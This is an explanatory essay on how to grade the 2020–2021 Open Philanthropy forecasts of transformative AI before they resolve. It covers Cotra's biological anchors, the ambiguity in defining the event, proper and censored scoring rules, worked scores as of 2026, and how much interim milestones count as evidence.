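# How to score long-range AI timeline forecasts before they resolve

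## The 2020–2021 forecasts and the event they predict

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Serious forecasts usually spread their probability over many years, which makes them hard to grade. Someone who in 2020 gave an event a 50% chance of happening by 2050 may have to wait thirty years for the answer, and other people will judge the forecast before then.

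The most debated forecasts came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers published several long reports on the arrival of *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning software with an impact on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Anyone who wants to score those reports has to find the probabilities in them and then do the harder work of establishing what event each one refers to.

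Open Philanthropy wanted TAI forecasts to help it decide how to allocate its money. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, had put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is why the later reports use the year 2036. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the most discussed of those reports, told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the date was a little arbitrary but that timelines affected what to fund. A plausible story for TAI within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk, and making specific bets about which institutions would build the systems and how. If TAI was plausible only 40 to 80 years out, slow, broad projects would make more sense, such as work with high school students. The funder's choices therefore depended more on whether TAI had about a 10% chance or almost no chance of arriving by 2036 than on whether the midpoint of the forecast fell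 in 2045 or 2055.

### How much computation, and when someone can afford it

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks when an AI developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single network that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it. She first estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She then estimates when somebody could pay for the training, given that methods improve, chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

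Step one starts from the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated in a separate report that a computer would need about 10^15 floating point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per second to do what a brain does. His central argument is that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of one to ten operations. Cotra raises the figure tenfold, to 10^16. She reasons that the things engineers design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts by a couple of factors of ten (she compares cameras with eyes), but that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten.

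That is the computation for running the model. Training costs far more, and Cotra estimates it with a formula:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which Cotra centres on about 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K·P^α is the number of training examples needed, where the constants K and α describe how that number grows with the size of the network. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that pass before the model gets a meaningful signal about whether it did well. That signal comes at once when the model predicts the next word of a text, but might take years when it runs a company. In *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial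 Intelligence*, an interview with Docker (2022), Cotra said that if feedback comes every hour instead of every second, training could take 3,600 times as much computation. She considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible and named H as her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on H, her medians for the neural network range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

So the neural-network estimate becomes three, for short, medium and long horizons. Cotra adds three more from other ways of estimating what it took to "train" a human being. She calls each of the six a *biological anchor* and gives it a weight.

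| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation while a person grows up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
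| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback over years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training resembles the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The missing 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

The numbers are rough. At 10^15 operations a second, the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence come to 10^24 operations, barely more than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Cotra judged that far too little and put her median for the lifetime anchor four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. For evolution, she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm. She told Filan that the whole distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

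Scott Alexander, who explained the method to a wide audience in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, illustrated the obvious objection with a story. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He notices that the moon travels through space, so he measures it and extrapolates the size of ocean liners until they are as big as the moon. Alexander thought that whether the brain is a better guide to AI than the moon is to spaceships depends on two assumptions: that natural and artificial designs usually have efficiencies within a few orders of magnitude of each other, and that computation drives AI progress fairly reliably. He accepted both, and let the report change his opinion at least a little. Someone who rejects either assumption has little reason to give weight to the table above.

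Step two is more conventional. It extrapolates three trends: the price of computation, the amount a developer will spend on one training run (a billion dollars by 2025, in Cotra's projection), and algorithmic progress, the yearly factor by which better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance. Write C_i(t) for the computation that anchor i requires with the methods of year t, and A(t) for the most computation anyone could buy in that year. If w_i is the weight of anchor i, then

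F(t) = Σ w_i · Pr(C_i(t) ≤ A(t))

(This F(t) is unrelated to the F in the training formula.) Over time, A(t) rises and the C_i(t) fall, so one anchor after another becomes attainable. The 10% outside the anchors never contributes to the best-guess curve, so the curve cannot rise above 90%.

F(t) is therefore the probability that training is *affordable* by year t. Cotra uses it as a proxy for the arrival of TAI and explains how it could err in either direction. Her date would be too late if many smaller, specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone trained one giant model. Developers might also have enough computation but lack the data or training environments, in which case the date would be too early. In her conversation with Docker, she said the result is conceptually something like an upper bound on the date, since people may find a cheaper path than brute force.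 She treats it as a median anyway, because forecasts of this kind have tended to expect AI too soon.

### Reading the curve

A *cumulative probability* is the chance that an event has happened by a stated date. It cannot fall as the date moves later, and the chance that the event happens within a period is the cumulative probability at the end of the period minus the one at the start. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes Cotra's results as about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model therefore puts 39 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or about two per year, and 31 in the second half of the century. The remaining 22 cover arrival after 2100 and the possibility that TAI never arrives.

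The *median date* is when the curve crosses 50%. A forecaster with this curve thinks TAI is very unlikely to arrive in any particular year, including 2050, although people often quote the median as if it were the prediction ("Cotra said 2050"). The curve is a *wide distribution*, which means it spreads its probability over many decades. It reaches 10% in 2031 and does not reach 90% this century.

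Cotra published three versions of the model. Her best guess gives a probability of 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100, with a median of 2050. The conservative version gives 2% and 60%, with a median of 2090, and the aggressive one gives 45% and 90%, with a median of 2040. The last two show how far she thought a reasonable person could go in each direction, so they are not the ends of a confidence interval, and their average does not represent her view.

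The 2050 median is Cotra's own stated view, a round number she chose to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her best-guess model crosses 50% in about 2052, the year Astral Codex Ten quotes, or in 2053 on a literal reading of the spreadsheet. She also suspected that the model gave too much probability to early dates, when unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could intervene, and too little to late ones, by which time researchers would probably have found paths that do not rely on scaling up the methods of 2020. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra recalled that her bottom line from the exercise was roughly 15% by 2036, a little under the best-guess model's 18%, with a median of about 2050, and that these were close to her all-things-considered probabilities at the time. These differences are too small to decide whether the forecast was good, but anyone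 who computes a score has to say whether it is for the model's forecast or Cotra's.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux". The report also carries a notice that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### The other forecasts

In his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of human-level AI without using comparisons to the brain. He considered only how long people have tried to build it, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded. His method builds on Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures in a row, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts at m/(n + m + 1). If each year of AI research counts as an attempt and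 there have been 70 years without success, the rule gives 20/91, or 22%, for the next 20 years and 70/141, or 50%, for the next 70.

Laplace's rule has an embarrassing feature, which is that with n = 0 it gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year. Davidson started from much lower values and let growth in researchers and computation count as additional attempts. His central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. By his curve TAI more likely than not stays away for the whole century. (Strictly, his report concerns artificial *general* intelligence, a distinction that matters below.)

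In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky combined these and other lines of evidence into a personal forecast of more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His table of evidence also includes a survey of AI researchers (about 20%, 50% and 70% for the same years) and a projection of past economic growth that implies an explosion between 2043 and 2065. He lists the median from Cotra's report as 2055, so at least four medians for that report are in circulation.

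| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, conservative | 2% | – | 60% | 2090 |
| Cotra, best guess | 18% | – | 80% | 2050 |
| Cotra, aggressive | 45% | – | 90% | 2040 |
| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% | about 2060 |

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) belongs in the same group, although its subject is risk rather than timelines. Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities to reach a risk of about 5% by 2070. His first premise is a timeline forecast, which gives a 65% chance that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic situation. This is consistent with Cotra's best guess of 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, but the event is different again, because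 Carlsmith asks only whether such systems could be built, whatever their effect on the economy.

### What would count as transformative AI

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution does little to specify the event being forecast. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and the later growth could hardly have happened without software. By that standard, one could argue that databases and spreadsheets were already transformative AI, which nobody in this debate wants to claim.

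Cotra therefore defines TAI numerically, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it "everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Another tenfold increase would raise today's 2–3% to 20–30%. At 20% a year, the world economy doubles in just under four years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half.

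This is much better, and it still leaves at least four different moments that could count as the arrival of TAI:

- A developer could afford the computation to train a transformative model. This is the moment Cotra's model calculates.
- A developer has such a system, and it would produce the growth if people used it freely.
- Businesses across the economy actually use it.
- World output actually grows by 20–30% a year.

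Cotra told Docker that she means the development of systems that *would* cause the acceleration if their makers sold them in a free market for every profitable use. If the makers instead used them for something else, such as seeking a military advantage, the growth might never appear in full. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by her colleagues at Open Philanthropy, restates her definition less carefully, as AI that "drives" world output to grow at that rate, and omits the condition about a free market.

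The gaps between these moments could run to years. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, points out that the method only predicts when a developer could train the model, and guesses that engineering, training and economic effect would take up to four more years. Near 2036 Cotra's curve rises by about two percentage points a year, so a four-year shift, which a reader of the headline would not notice, changes a forecast of 18% by seven or eight points.

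Cotra's definition assumes that AI is used wherever it is profitable, which depends on what the law allows, what electricity and chips cost, and how long firms have had to reorganise around AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds that growth models often yield explosive growth when AI can replace human labour on most or all tasks, but devotes most of its length to reasons this might not happen, including regulation. Cotra's definition does not specify whether regulations remain in place, and whether a system passes her test could depend on this.

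*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a program that can do everything a human can do, about as well. Cotra chose TAI partly to avoid that idea and the arguments it invites about whether a machine can love. She still pictures something close to AGI, a "virtual human" who could do the range of things a remote worker does, as well and as cheaply. She considers this sufficient for TAI but not quite necessary, because a transformative model could have gaps and be somewhat less capable overall. On this view TAI may come before AGI, though it probably comes after if TAI is dated by the growth figures. Readers often use the terms interchangeably. For example, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes Cotra's estimate as a median of 30 years to AGI.

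More recent forecasts often date a different event, the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning a system better than the best people at developing AI. Such a system could exist while robots, hospitals and building sites carry on much as before. Karnofsky's preferred milestone lies somewhere in between. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes it as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. AI that speeds up research would bring TAI sooner. Cotra gave an example in 2022 when she explained why she had "lowered [her] bar" for what transformative means. If TAI is ten years of research away and a new system makes that research ten times faster, TAI is one year away. That still leaves a year between the two events, and the factor of ten is an assumption.

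### Two judges in December 2026

Late 2026 is a good test of this because the evidence is mixed. AI systems now prove famous theorems, but economic growth looks ordinary. The world economy was growing at 2–3% a year when Cotra wrote, and growth since then has come nowhere near the 20–30% that her criterion requires.

Suppose two judges have to decide whether TAI has arrived. They agree about the theorems and the growth figures, and even that the best existing systems would push world growth to 20% if every firm that could profit from them had five years to adopt them. One judge reads the definition as Open Philanthropy's growth report puts it, looks at the statistics and answers no, while the other reads it as Cotra explained it to Docker and answers yes. No further fact could settle their disagreement, because it is about the meaning of a sentence written in 2020.

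Without the supposition, the case for "yes" is weak, even on Cotra's conditional reading. Proving a famous theorem can be an astonishing achievement and still add almost nothing to world output. The definition requires the ability to take over a large share of what workers do, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of that. Profit incentives also weigh against "yes". If current systems could multiply growth by ten, whoever deployed them would earn enormous sums, and it would be strange for most of that money to go unclaimed for long.

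The words "for long" matter because a powerful technology can take time to affect growth. In a later interview about AI companies' plans to rely on AI itself for safety work, Cotra explained why people disagree about AI's eventual effect. Electricity, radio, computers and the internet all spread without lifting growth much beyond 2% a year, and one camp takes this as evidence that AI will do the same. The other camp replies that 2% is itself a historical anomaly, since growth in 3000 BC was about 0.1%, and that growth has accelerated before. Neither camp would expect a powerful technology to show up clearly in the national accounts in its first year or two. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore rules out TAI if the term requires faster growth to have already happened, but only counts against TAI in Cotra's sense.

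Opinions differ on how much this vagueness matters. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* calls the term "well-defined" in the existing literature, which is hard to reconcile with the two judges. Karnofsky conceded to a critic that the concept is quite vague and not something he could hand to professional forecasters, but said he had seen no better way of pointing at what matters. *Broad Timelines*, an essay in favour of wide forecasts, defends that position with an example. Perhaps 1% of remote jobs will stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships. That 1% might then prevent a definition strict enough to be uncontroversial from being met, even though those jobs don't affect anything people care about. This is a fair point about what is worth forecasting, but it is less help to someone who has to grade the forecast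 afterwards.

Grading a forecast requires a *resolution*, the point at which an agreed rule determines whether and when the event happened. Neither Cotra's definition nor Karnofsky's specifies a judge, a data series or a waiting period. The obvious fix is to use measured world growth, but that could delay resolution by years. If a developer finished a transformative system in December 2035, Cotra's forecast for 2036 would have come true by her definition, but the world economy might not finish doubling until the end of 2039, and the official figures would come out later still. If the developer kept the system for military use, the growth figures might never reflect it.

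## What it shows that the event has not happened yet

If the judge who answers "no" is right, TAI will not have arrived by the end of 2026. All the forecasts from 2020 and 2021 allowed for this, but they gave it different probabilities. Six years without TAI were almost certain under Cotra's conservative version but only likely under her aggressive one. The absence of TAI would therefore be evidence about the forecasts, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

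Statisticians call this *right-censoring*. They know that an event had not happened by a certain date, but not when it will happen. For example, when a medical trial ends after two years, doctors know that some patients are still alive, but not when those patients will die.

### Grading a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, treated here as a penalty, so lower is better. If the penalty is the distance between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, she can do better by pretending to be certain. For example, if she believes TAI has an 18% chance of arriving by 2036, stating 18% gives her an expected penalty of 0.18 × 0.82 + 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.30, while stating 0% gives her an expected penalty of only 0.18.

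A *proper scoring rule* removes this temptation because a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. The rule is strictly proper if any other statement has a worse expected score. In the standard paper on the subject, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) consider the property essential for evaluating forecasts. Three of the rules they discuss are useful here.

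The *Brier score* squares the distance, so the penalty for stating a probability of q is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. In the example, the expected penalty is now 0.15 for an honest forecast and 0.18 for a false 0%.

The *log score* is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she said 18%, her penalty is −ln 0.18 = 1.71 if the event happens and −ln 0.82 = 0.20 if it doesn't. The penalty is infinite if she gave zero probability to what happened. For a forecast over dates, the penalty is −ln f(t), where the density f(t) is the probability per year around date t.

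The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades the whole curve F. For every date s, it takes the Brier score for the question "has it happened by s?" and adds the results up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

Here t is the date of the event, and 1{s ≥ t} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 at t, and the CRPS measures how far the forecaster's curve departs from that jump. The score is in units of time. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, her CRPS is the number of years she was off by.

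The log score and the CRPS can disagree. Suppose TAI arrives in 2031, and one forecaster had put nearly all her probability on 2030 and another on 2070. If both gave 2031 the same small density, they get the same log score, but the CRPS strongly favours the first. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses. The opposing argument is that a forecaster should be scored only on the probability she gave to what actually happened. Such rules are called *local*, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recounts a proof that, for continuous quantities such as dates, every smooth, local and proper rule is a version of the log score.

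I would give near misses some credit when scoring AI timelines, because if the event happens in 2031, a funder who planned for 2030 will be much better prepared than one who planned for 2070.

 The log score has a different advantage, which is that the difference between two forecasters' penalties translates directly into a measure of evidence.

### When the record only reads "not yet"

All three rules need an outcome, and there isn't one yet. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) handles this by censoring the forecast at the same date as the data. At a cut-off date c, the record contains either an arrival date up to c or the entry "not yet". The method therefore keeps the forecast's curve up to c, assigns all the remaining probability, 1 − F(c), to the single outcome "not yet", and applies the ordinary rule to the result.

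If the event has not happened by c, the penalties become:

- Log score: −ln(1 − F(c))
- Brier score for the question "by date c?": F(c)²
- CRPS: ∫ F(s)² ds, taken from the start of the forecast to c

If the event happens before c, the log penalty is −ln f(t), as before. This replaces the earlier penalty for "not yet", because the density at t already accounts for the years without the event.

Scoring only the forecasts whose events have already happened can favor a forecaster who expects events too soon. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products that each fail after a random number of months. One invented forecaster, HighInfoHannah, knows most of what determines each failure and states the right probabilities. Another, PessimisticPenny, has the same information but expects failures too soon. With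 the full record, Hannah gets the better average CRPS, 0.495 against 0.576 (lower is better). Taggart and colleagues then cut off the record after four months, when about 21% of the products had failed, and scored the forecasts for those products only. Penny then got the better score, 0.237 against Hannah's 0.315.

She won because products that fail within four months are all early failures, which favors someone who always expects early failures. Grading only the AI predictions whose events had already happened would likewise favor forecasters who always expect early dates. When Taggart and colleagues applied the censored scores to all 10,000 products, Hannah came first again.

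A grader of AI forecasts should also not use the forecast itself to fill in what the record lacks, for example by using Cotra's own curve to guess what happens after 2026 and then crediting her with the guess. Jonkers and colleagues tested scoring rules of this kind in four simulated settings where they knew the true distribution, which a sound rule should rank first. Several of the rules failed, and in one setting some of them ranked the true distribution last of five. The censored scores they propose ranked it first every time.

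### Six years, scored

The published figures are for 2036, so a grader must derive a probability for 2026. The simplest way is to spread each forecast's probability by 2036 evenly over the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, so six sixteenths of it falls by the end of 2026. Cotra's best guess then gives 0.375 × 18% = 6.75%, for a log penalty of −ln(0.9325) = 0.07. The table adds a hypothetical rival who gave TAI a 50% chance by 2030, spread evenly over ten years.

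| Forecast | Chance of TAI by end of 2026 | Log penalty | Brier penalty | CRPS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, conservative | 0.75% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 hour |
| Davidson | 3% | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 16 hours |
| Cotra, best guess | 6.75% | 0.07 | 0.005 | 3 days |
| Cotra, aggressive | 16.9% | 0.18 | 0.028 | 21 days |
| Hypothetical rival | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 | 66 days |

All three rules produce the same order, with the most cautious forecast first. Log penalties should be compared by their difference, which is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable one forecast made the observation than the other did. The conservative version gave six years without TAI a probability of 99.25% and the rival gave them 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.4 to 1, which is only weak evidence for the conservative version. The rival's log penalty is almost fifty times the conservative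 one, but the ratio of two penalties has no useful meaning.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) gives this reading of log scores a formal basis. It proves that a test based on the censored log score corresponds to a Neyman–Pearson test, the classical method of choosing between two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence. Someone who put 50% on each of those two forecasts at the start of 2021 should now put 59% on the cautious one and 41% on the bold one. The ratio for Cotra's conservative version against her best guess is only 1.06.

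The even spread is crude. It gives Cotra 11% by 2030, where her model gives about 8%, and it gives Davidson 5%, where a review of timeline forecasts by Epoch AI lists 6%. Epoch AI interpolated some of the figures in that review. With the 8% and 6% figures, the penalties would be about 0.05 for Cotra and 0.04 for Davidson. Epoch AI also notes that Cotra's projections only start in 2025, so a grader has to assume something about the first few years. These choices make little difference, because no reasonable curve for either forecast puts a large share of the probability before 2027.

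Under Laplace's rule, which Davidson built on, six more years of failure lower the estimated chance of success in the next 20 years only from 22% to 21%.

A forecast can lose only so much because the event has not happened yet. If it gave probability p to arrival by some date, and the date passes without the event, no rival can gain a likelihood ratio of more than 1/(1 − p) over it. To lose by 20 to 1, a forecaster must have given the event at least a 95% chance by then. Cotra's best guess never assigns a probability that high. If TAI had still not arrived in 2100, her conservative version would lead her best guess by only 2 to 1.

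A forecast that TAI will never arrive has the best possible score today, a penalty of zero under every scoring rule. The penalty will stay at zero until TAI arrives, when the log penalty will become infinite.

### What lies beyond the cut-off

Jonkers and colleagues prove that a censored score can test a forecast only over the period the data cover. If two forecasts agree up to the cut-off, they get the same score, however much they differ afterwards. In their medical example, a study follows patients for two years, so any claim about their risk over five years has to rely on extrapolation.

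Two forecasters might both give TAI a 5% chance by the end of 2026, with one forecast's probability reaching 50% in 2040 and the other's in 2090. They would give a funder very different advice, but today they have the same score, −ln(0.95), or about 0.05.

Those happen to be the medians of Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions, whose log penalties are 0.18 and 0.01. The penalties differ only because the two versions assign different probabilities to the years before 2027. A grader who scores the medians alone will see that they contribute nothing to the difference.

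Taggart and colleagues show how to do that. A *quantile* is the date by which a forecast reaches a given probability, so the median is the 50% quantile. The ordinary penalty for a median is half the number of years between it and the actual date. Under censoring, the grader first replaces any date later than the cut-off with the cut-off. At the end of 2026, medians of 2040 and 2090 both become "end of 2026", and so does the unknown arrival date, so both medians get a penalty of zero. A median at the end of 2022 already has a penalty of two years.

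The same method works for any other quantile, and for intervals between quantiles. It fails for the *mean* arrival date, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities. For example, two forecasters graded in 2040 might both give a 90% chance to 2030, while the first puts the remaining 10% on 2050 and the second puts it on 2100. Their means are 2032 and 2037, but they give the same probability to everything a grader could observe by 2040. Under any scoring rule based on that record, the same answer therefore has the best expected score for both forecasters, so the rule cannot reward both for stating their true means. This problem does not arise for their medians, which are both 2030.

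The mean has a further problem for TAI, because a forecast that gives some probability to "never", as Cotra's does, has no finite mean. Taggart and colleagues point out that the censored scores still work in this case, because they count "never" as part of the probability after the cut-off.

More data would help less than one might expect. In one test, Taggart and colleagues used a six-month cut-off to compare 90% quantiles from two forecasters, one of whom had better information. In about 97% of cases, both quantiles fell beyond the cut-off and so counted as the same date. Ten thousand cases were not enough to tell the forecasters apart, but 500,000 were.

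A ranking can also reverse as the cut-off moves. OptimisticOmar, another of the invented forecasters, has good information but expects failures too late. ModInfoMuli has less information but states the right probabilities given what he knows. Omar scores better when the cut-off is six months, but Muli overtakes him when it is twelve. Taggart and colleagues explain that the censored CRPS measures accuracy only for people whose decisions depend on dates before the cut-off. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether to plan for TAI within 10 to 20 years, which in 2020 meant roughly 2030 to 2040. A score calculated in 2026 does not cover those dates.

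### If TAI arrived in 2030

TAI's arrival would be much more informative. On the same even spread, the probability of arrival in 2030 is 2.8% in Cotra's aggressive version, 1.1% in her best guess and 0.125% in her conservative version. If TAI arrived that year, the evidence would favour the aggressive version over the best guess by 2.5 to 1, and the best guess over the conservative version by 9 to 1. It would favour the hypothetical rival, which puts 5% on that year, over the conservative version by 40 to 1, whereas in 2026 the evidence favours the conservative version over the rival by 1.4 to 1.

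These ratios depend more on the even spread than the penalties for 2026 do. Cotra's model gives 8% before 2030 and reaches 10% in 2031, so its figure for 2030 could be nearer two percentage points than one. The difference between 9 to 1 and, say, 15 to 1 is therefore too uncertain to rely on. But the asymmetry would remain under any sensible redrawing of the curves, because all the forecasts made it likely that the years to 2026 would pass without TAI, while the probabilities they gave to an early arrival differ by large factors.

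### One event is not a track record

Even if the event happened in 2030, a grader couldn't tell from that alone whether a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that the things she calls 18% likely happen about 18% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery define calibration as statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, and checking it takes many observations. On twenty independent questions, a calibrated forecaster who says 18% each time should see about four events, and one who says 45% should see about nine, so a grader could begin to tell them apart. With one question, either outcome is compatible with both forecasts.

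Cotra's probabilities for TAI by 2036, by 2050 and by 2100 all concern one event, so they don't provide three independent tests. If TAI arrives in 2031, all three predictions come true together. The CRPS adds up Brier scores for every date, but it still scores a forecast of a single event. Collecting forecasts from a hundred people wouldn't add more events to score, since they would all be about the same arrival.

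Gneiting and Raftery note that people usually rank forecasting methods by their average score over a fixed set of cases. Weather services have many cases, but TAI will provide only one. Even hundreds of cases may not show clearly which method is better. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood forecasting systems using 665 sets of forecasts for eight places on an Australian river system. One system was better on the CRPS by a statistically significant margin, but the difference was no longer significant when they scored only the middle half of each forecast's range, for minor floods.

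A likelihood ratio still makes sense for a single event, because it only compares two forecasts. It can favour Cotra's aggressive version over her conservative one without showing that either was calibrated. To assess calibration, a grader would need her forecasts of other events, such as the milestones that come before TAI.

### If somebody stops the clock

The censored scores also depend on an assumption that Jonkers and colleagues call conditional independent censoring. Given what the grader knows about each case, the time at which observation stops must carry no information about when the event would have happened. Medical researchers worry about this a lot, because if the sickest patients tend to drop out of a study, those who remain will make the disease look milder than it is.

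A cut-off at the end of 2026 is safe if the grader chose the date without regard to AI progress. Jonkers and colleagues note that a date fixed by design is automatically independent of when the event happens. That independence might fail if graders tend to publish their scores after a disappointing year for AI, or just after a spectacular one.

A deliberate pause is harder to handle, because governments are more likely to order one when AI looks close. Suppose they halt the training of the most advanced systems in 2029. A grader who wants to know how fast AI would have developed without interference might treat the pause as the end of observation and record "not by 2029". That record would leave out the evidence the pause provides about when AI would otherwise have arrived.

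In 50 of 100 hypothetical worlds, TAI would arrive in 2030 if nobody interfered, and in the other 50 it would arrive in 2060. Governments order a pause in 2029 in 30 of the first group, where the danger is visible, and in 5 of the second. TAI then arrives in 2030 in 20 of the 65 worlds without a pause, or 31%. Scored on those 65 worlds, a forecaster who correctly gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2030 without interference would look overconfident. In the worlds with a pause, she would be penalised because TAI had not arrived in 2029, although 30 of those 35 worlds were a year away from it.

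Jonkers and colleagues warn that when a hidden factor affects both the event and the end of observation, one generally cannot work out the size of the distortion from the data alone. A grader would need a separate estimate of how much more likely a pause becomes as TAI approaches, and people who disagree about timelines would probably disagree about that too.

One solution is to forecast what will actually happen, including any pauses. Observation then continues through a pause, and a forecaster who failed to foresee it gets a worse score. The other is to make the forecast conditional on no slowdown and cancel it if one occurs, as bookmakers return stakes when a match is called off. This is reasonable, but "if there is no slowdown" has two meanings. In the example, the chance of TAI by 2030 is 50% if everyone is prevented from interfering, and 31% among the worlds where nobody happens to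 interfere. A proper score that cancels the paused cases rewards the forecaster for saying 31%, which may not be the probability she meant.

The 2020 and 2021 forecasts are hard to classify as either assuming no interference or allowing for it. Cotra's model leaves out events that could hamper AI development, as Epoch AI points out, so its 18% by 2036 is close to a forecast that assumes no interference. Her own figure of roughly 15% made some allowance for regulation and other bottlenecks. The choice between the two figures could matter a great deal after a long pause in AI development, but so far it hardly matters, since 15% gives a penalty of 0.06 for 2026 and 18% gives 0.07.

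In Davidson's method, whether the years of a pause count as failures to build AI depends on how an attempt is defined. If every calendar year is an attempt, they count, and the method lowers the probability accordingly. If attempts depend on the amount of research or computation, a pause that stopped the work would add no failures. Less drastic measures would be harder to classify. A licensing law might delay the largest training runs by six months, for example, and nobody specified in 2020 how much delay would be enough to cancel a forecast.

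## When an interim milestone counts as evidence

The absence of TAI over the past six years is little help in ranking the 2020 and 2021 forecasts. To grade them before they resolve, people use *interim milestones*, such as the cost of a training run, a benchmark score or a computer's proof of a famous theorem. These occur every few months. A milestone is evidence about timelines only if it is more likely in a world where TAI comes early than in one where it comes late.

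A link between the milestone and the long-range outcome is enough to change somebody's forecast, but the milestone favours one forecaster over another only if they also gave it different probabilities. If both thought it 90% likely that a computer would pass a certain exam by 2025, the pass favours neither forecaster, however impressive it was.

### A big change of mind, a small penalty

Suppose two forecasters disagree about whether TAI will arrive by 2036. The cautious one gives it 18%, as Cotra's best-guess model does, and the bold one gives it 45%, as her aggressive version does. They agree about an invented milestone for 2026, which has a probability of 0.8 if TAI will arrive by 2036 and 0.2 if it won't. Before the result, they expect the milestone with these probabilities:

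Cautious: 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.308

Bold: 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.47

When the milestone happens, the cautious forecaster's probability of TAI by 2036 rises to 0.144/0.308, or 47%, by Bayes' theorem. This is roughly her rival's initial probability. The milestone favors the bold forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 0.47/0.308, or about 1.5 to 1, although a critic could easily present the cautious forecaster's update as an admission that her rival was right. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 60% on the bold forecaster and 40% on the cautious one.

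| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036, before the result | 18% | 45% |
| Probability given to the milestone | 31% | 47% |
| TAI by 2036, if the milestone happens | 47% | 77% |
| TAI by 2036, if it doesn't | 5% | 17% |

The milestone is four times as likely if arrival is early than if it is late (0.8 against 0.2), so she shifts her forecast a lot towards early arrival. It is much weaker evidence about her skill as a forecaster, because she had allowed for both possibilities and given the milestone a 31% chance. A large change in a forecast can therefore be only weak evidence against the forecaster.

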